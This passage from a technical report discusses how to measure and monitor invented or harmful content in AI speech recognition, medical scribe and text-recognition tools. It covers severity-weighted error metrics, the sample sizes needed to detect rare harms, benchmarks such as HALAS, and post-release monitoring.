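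The measured failure rate can depend as much on the reviewers' instructions as on the tool. For their study of scribes, Fox and colleagues had an AI model search 565 notes for possible errors, and 5,898 candidates passed a filter for importance. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one failure, including omissions. When the team gave 1,295 of the candidates to the same model with a more lenient instruction, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure.

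A strict standard produces findings that are hard to dispute, but it misses real errors. A physician who did not know the panel's verdicts upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, but also judged all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be failures. Those nine came from rejections that the panel had rated important. A company can therefore lower its error rate by rewording the prompt that sets the standard, and comparing two published rates is of little use unless the instructions match.

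The instructions have to specify whether an inference counts as an invention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) accepts a claim in a medical note if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it from the symptoms, but always counts a specific medicine, dose or duration with no equivalent in the source as hallucinated. This is workable for a note that a doctor will read, but a tool should leave even reasonable inferences out of a police transcript.

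### Weighting severity by use

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare 298 patient utterances with their automatic transcripts. The clinicians judged whether someone who had only the transcript would have understood the patient's condition differently and, if so, whether the difference would have had minimal or significant impact. They agreed on 79% of the cases before discussing the rest. Word error rate (WER) and the other standard measures corresponded poorly to their judgments.

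The team then optimised the instructions given to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that it would imitate the clinicians, with a heavy penalty for missing a significant error. The model matched their final label in 90% of the test examples, but there were only 50, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. A model like this could help sort thousands of outputs, but its accuracy is too uncertain to certify that none is dangerous.

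Nguyen and Zang build severity into the character error rate. Where CER counts every error as 1, their version adds up severities s between 0 and 1 and divides by the number m of characters in the correct text:

$$\text{semCER} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i s_i$$

In one line of 35 characters, six errors give a character error rate (CER) of 17.1%. Their severities add up to 1.90, so semCER, which weights each error by its severity, is 5.4%. The severities also help decide what to check first. The tenth of errors with the highest severities contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the tenth that readers rated worst.

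But severity here means that a reader cannot notice and repair the error. A "bitch towel" in a children's video might score low, because any adult can see that it should be a beach towel. A word-level version of the formula would improve on WER by scoring the nine wrong articles at about zero. But if each of Whisper's nine invented words had the maximum severity, the 1,000-word interview would score 0.9%, the same as its WER. The same invention in a 10,000-word interview would score only 0.09%, because the score shrinks as the document grows.

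Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, avoid this dilution by basing the score mainly on the worst error in a transcript. An error scores about 0 if the situation stays the same, 1 if the listener would understand the situation differently but the intended outcome stays the same, and 2 if the outcome changes. The number of errors always adds less than a third of a point. A transcript with nine wrong articles would therefore score near 0, while one with "depart at fifty" for "depart at fifteen" could score 2.

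This score is based only on the correct text and the transcript, so it doesn't reflect how the transcript will be used. An invented assault may have no consequences in a transcript of a fairy tale, but it could start an investigation if the recording came from a child-protection interview. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) asks how similar errors affect people in medical records, workplace communication and casual texting, and calls for affected users to identify the failures that matter most. Consulting users is slower than running a program, but developers are poorly placed to guess how a misquote will harm a patient or employee.

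Testers should also avoid combining different kinds of harm into one score. If a swear word weighs 1 and an invented medicine weighs 100, then 100 fewer swear words would offset an extra invented medicine. RxScribe Bench separately counts invented medicines, invented clinical details and invented administrative details.

### How many tests a rare harm requires

If a tool adds harm to one output in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 tests find a case is

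$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

So about nine out of ten such tests would find nothing. To rule out a rate higher than p with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean outputs n that a tool with that rate would have produced them all only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For p = 1/10,000, that is about 30,000 clean outputs. The table applies this to a service with a million uses a day.

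| Outputs tested | Chance of finding a case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Highest plausible rate if all are clean | Harmful outputs a day at that highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 330 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The harmful text that Whisper invented in 2023 was easy to find by comparison. It appeared in 1 in 220 transcripts, so 1,000 tests would have had about a 99% chance of turning up at least one case.

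The calculation assumes that the outputs are a random sample of real use and that the check never misses a case. If the check finds only 58.5% of cases, testers need about 51,000 clean outputs (30,000 / 0.585). They also need time to check them, since listening once to 30,000 ten-second recordings takes 83 hours.

Testing difficult inputs separately saves much of this effort. Suppose that 5% of recordings contain long silences and that the tool adds harm to 1 in 500 of those, compared with 1 in 50,000 of the others. The overall rate is

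$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{500} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}400}$$

A test of 1,000 ordinary recordings has about an 11% chance of finding a case, while a test of 1,000 recordings with long silences has an 86% chance. The tester can convert the second result into an overall rate only if they know that recordings with long silences make up 5% of use. The need to know this share is one reason to collect ordinary inputs first.

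Comparing groups takes still more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like 1.7% versus 1.2%, the rates on AphasiaBank, a study needs about 9,000 recordings per group. If the rates are 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 per group. For rare harms, it is more practical to compare how often the tool invents any text and assume that the harmful part follows roughly the same pattern.

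### HALAS and other benchmarks

Automatic detectors of invented text would make large tests much cheaper. HALAS, the collection of annotated earnings calls that Barański and colleagues released in June 2026, is the best check of how well these detectors work on natural speech. It has 3,611 clips, each with transcripts from seven recognisers. Ten paid annotators marked the transcripts by comparing them with the audio instead of the supplied reference text, which was often wrong. The first two annotators of each clip agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

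People can therefore recognise invented words quite reliably when they listen, but programs do much worse. WER is a weak guide even here, because some clips with an invention had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16. The table shows how well four detectors found Whisper large-v3's inventions.

| Detector | Flags that were correct | Inventions found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, given the correct text | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
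| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the correct text | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Classifier on one layer of Whisper's decoder | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Classifier on three layers | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |

The classifiers did better even though they did not use the correct text. They were trained on HALAS's own annotations, which may explain part of their lead. They also need access to the recogniser's internal activity, so outsiders testing a commercial service cannot use them.

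Even the best detector would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where inventions are much rarer than in HALAS. The published scores imply that about 15% of the test clips had one in Whisper's transcript, and that the three-layer classifier also flagged about 9% of the clean clips. If only 1.2% of recordings contain an invention, as on AphasiaBank, the share of flags that are correct falls to

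$$\frac{0.585 \times 0.012}{0.585 \times 0.012 + 0.087 \times 0.988} \approx 7.6\%$$

or one in 13. Ordinary clips are easier than these, so the detector would probably flag fewer clean ones, but reviewers would still have plenty to discard.

Other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are also meant to measure more than a tool's average accuracy. The table includes the scribe study because Fox and colleagues released their findings and instructions for others to reuse.

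| Work | What it tests | Separates inventions from other errors? | Scores consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Speech recognisers | Yes, by human annotation | Distortion of meaning, graded by a language model |
| Atwany and colleagues | Speech recognisers | Yes, with a language model | No |
| Koudounas and colleagues | Speech recognisers | Partly | No |
| *MondegreensEval* | Speech recognisers | Tests only words that sound alike | No |
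| He and colleagues | Reading damaged documents | Yes, by labelling damaged characters | No |
| Vasileva and Sim | Translation by language models | Yes | No |
| Ellis and colleagues | Transcripts of patients' speech | No | Clinical impact |
| Lu and colleagues | Speech recognisers | No | Effect on the outcome |
| Nguyen and Zang | Text recognition | No | Whether a reader can repair the error |
| Somil and colleagues | Reading prescriptions | Yes | Three tiers of harm |
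| Fox and colleagues | AI scribes | Yes, by type of failure | Clinical severity |

Koudounas and colleagues separate inventions only partly because their score for invented words mixes three kinds of error:

$$0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

Here r stands for the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words. Insertions count most, but a plain mishearing raises the score too.

The two entries that isolate invented content and grade its harm are medical. They grade clinical danger, so an insult or a sexual sentence would hardly affect the result. The translation research on added toxicity counts insults but not false diagnoses. A developer of a general transcription tool would have to combine several of these benchmarks and also write a harm scale for the tool's users.

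### Monitoring after release

A service used a million times a day produces more outputs in an hour than most tests contain, but hardly anyone checks them. User reports are the easiest way to learn of failures, but they cover only the failures that somebody notices. If a tool produces 100 harmful outputs a day and readers report one in 200, the company receives one report every two days on average. A rise in reports may mean that the tool has got worse, or only that a newspaper article prompted more people to report.

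A report button is more useful if the people whose words the tool converted also have it. The author of a translated post knows what they wrote, and a patient who reads the scribe's note knows what they said. The report should include the source, the output, the date and the software version, because engineers can't reproduce an error from a complaint about "a rude caption" alone.

Public databases preserve the cases that reach the press. The AI Incident Database lists Louise Littlejohn's voicemail as incident 981, with a short description, the companies involved and a single news report. An entry like this can't show how often such errors happen, but it can suggest test inputs, such as dates spoken over a bad phone line. The database also accepts "variants", which are further cases with the same cause, system and kind of harm, without requiring outside evidence. It could therefore include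 many failures that never become news, though with weaker verification.

Companies often change a model without telling its users. OpenAI's update of late 2023 removed most of Whisper's known inventions, but an update could also add new ones. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of their three scribes, so they could identify the products only by the dates when the notes were generated.

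An organisation that depends on such a tool should re-test it on a schedule. Re-running a fixed set of past failures quickly shows whether an old problem has returned. But the developer may have corrected the tool for only those examples, so each test also needs a fresh random sample. Running the same blank recordings and damaged pages through the tool every week takes little effort and would reveal most large changes.

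None of these tests work if the tool erases the source, as Nabla's did. But keeping every recording poses a serious privacy risk, because consultations contain intimate details and a voice identifies the speaker. Stolen recordings could do more harm than the errors they were kept to catch. Patients may also say less if they know that a hospital stores the audio.

Sampling reduces the number of recordings a service has to keep. A service with a million uses a day could keep one recording in 1,000 for 30 days, with the speakers' consent. It would then hold 30,000 recordings at any time, enough to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 if reviewers checked them all and found no added harm. However, people discussing abuse or mental illness may be more likely to refuse consent, so the sample could underrepresent the conversations in which an invented sentence matters most.

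Checking one recording in a thousand also doesn't help the other 999 people. For medical notes and witness statements, the tool could keep each recording until the patient or witness has read the text and had a couple of weeks to object, then delete it.
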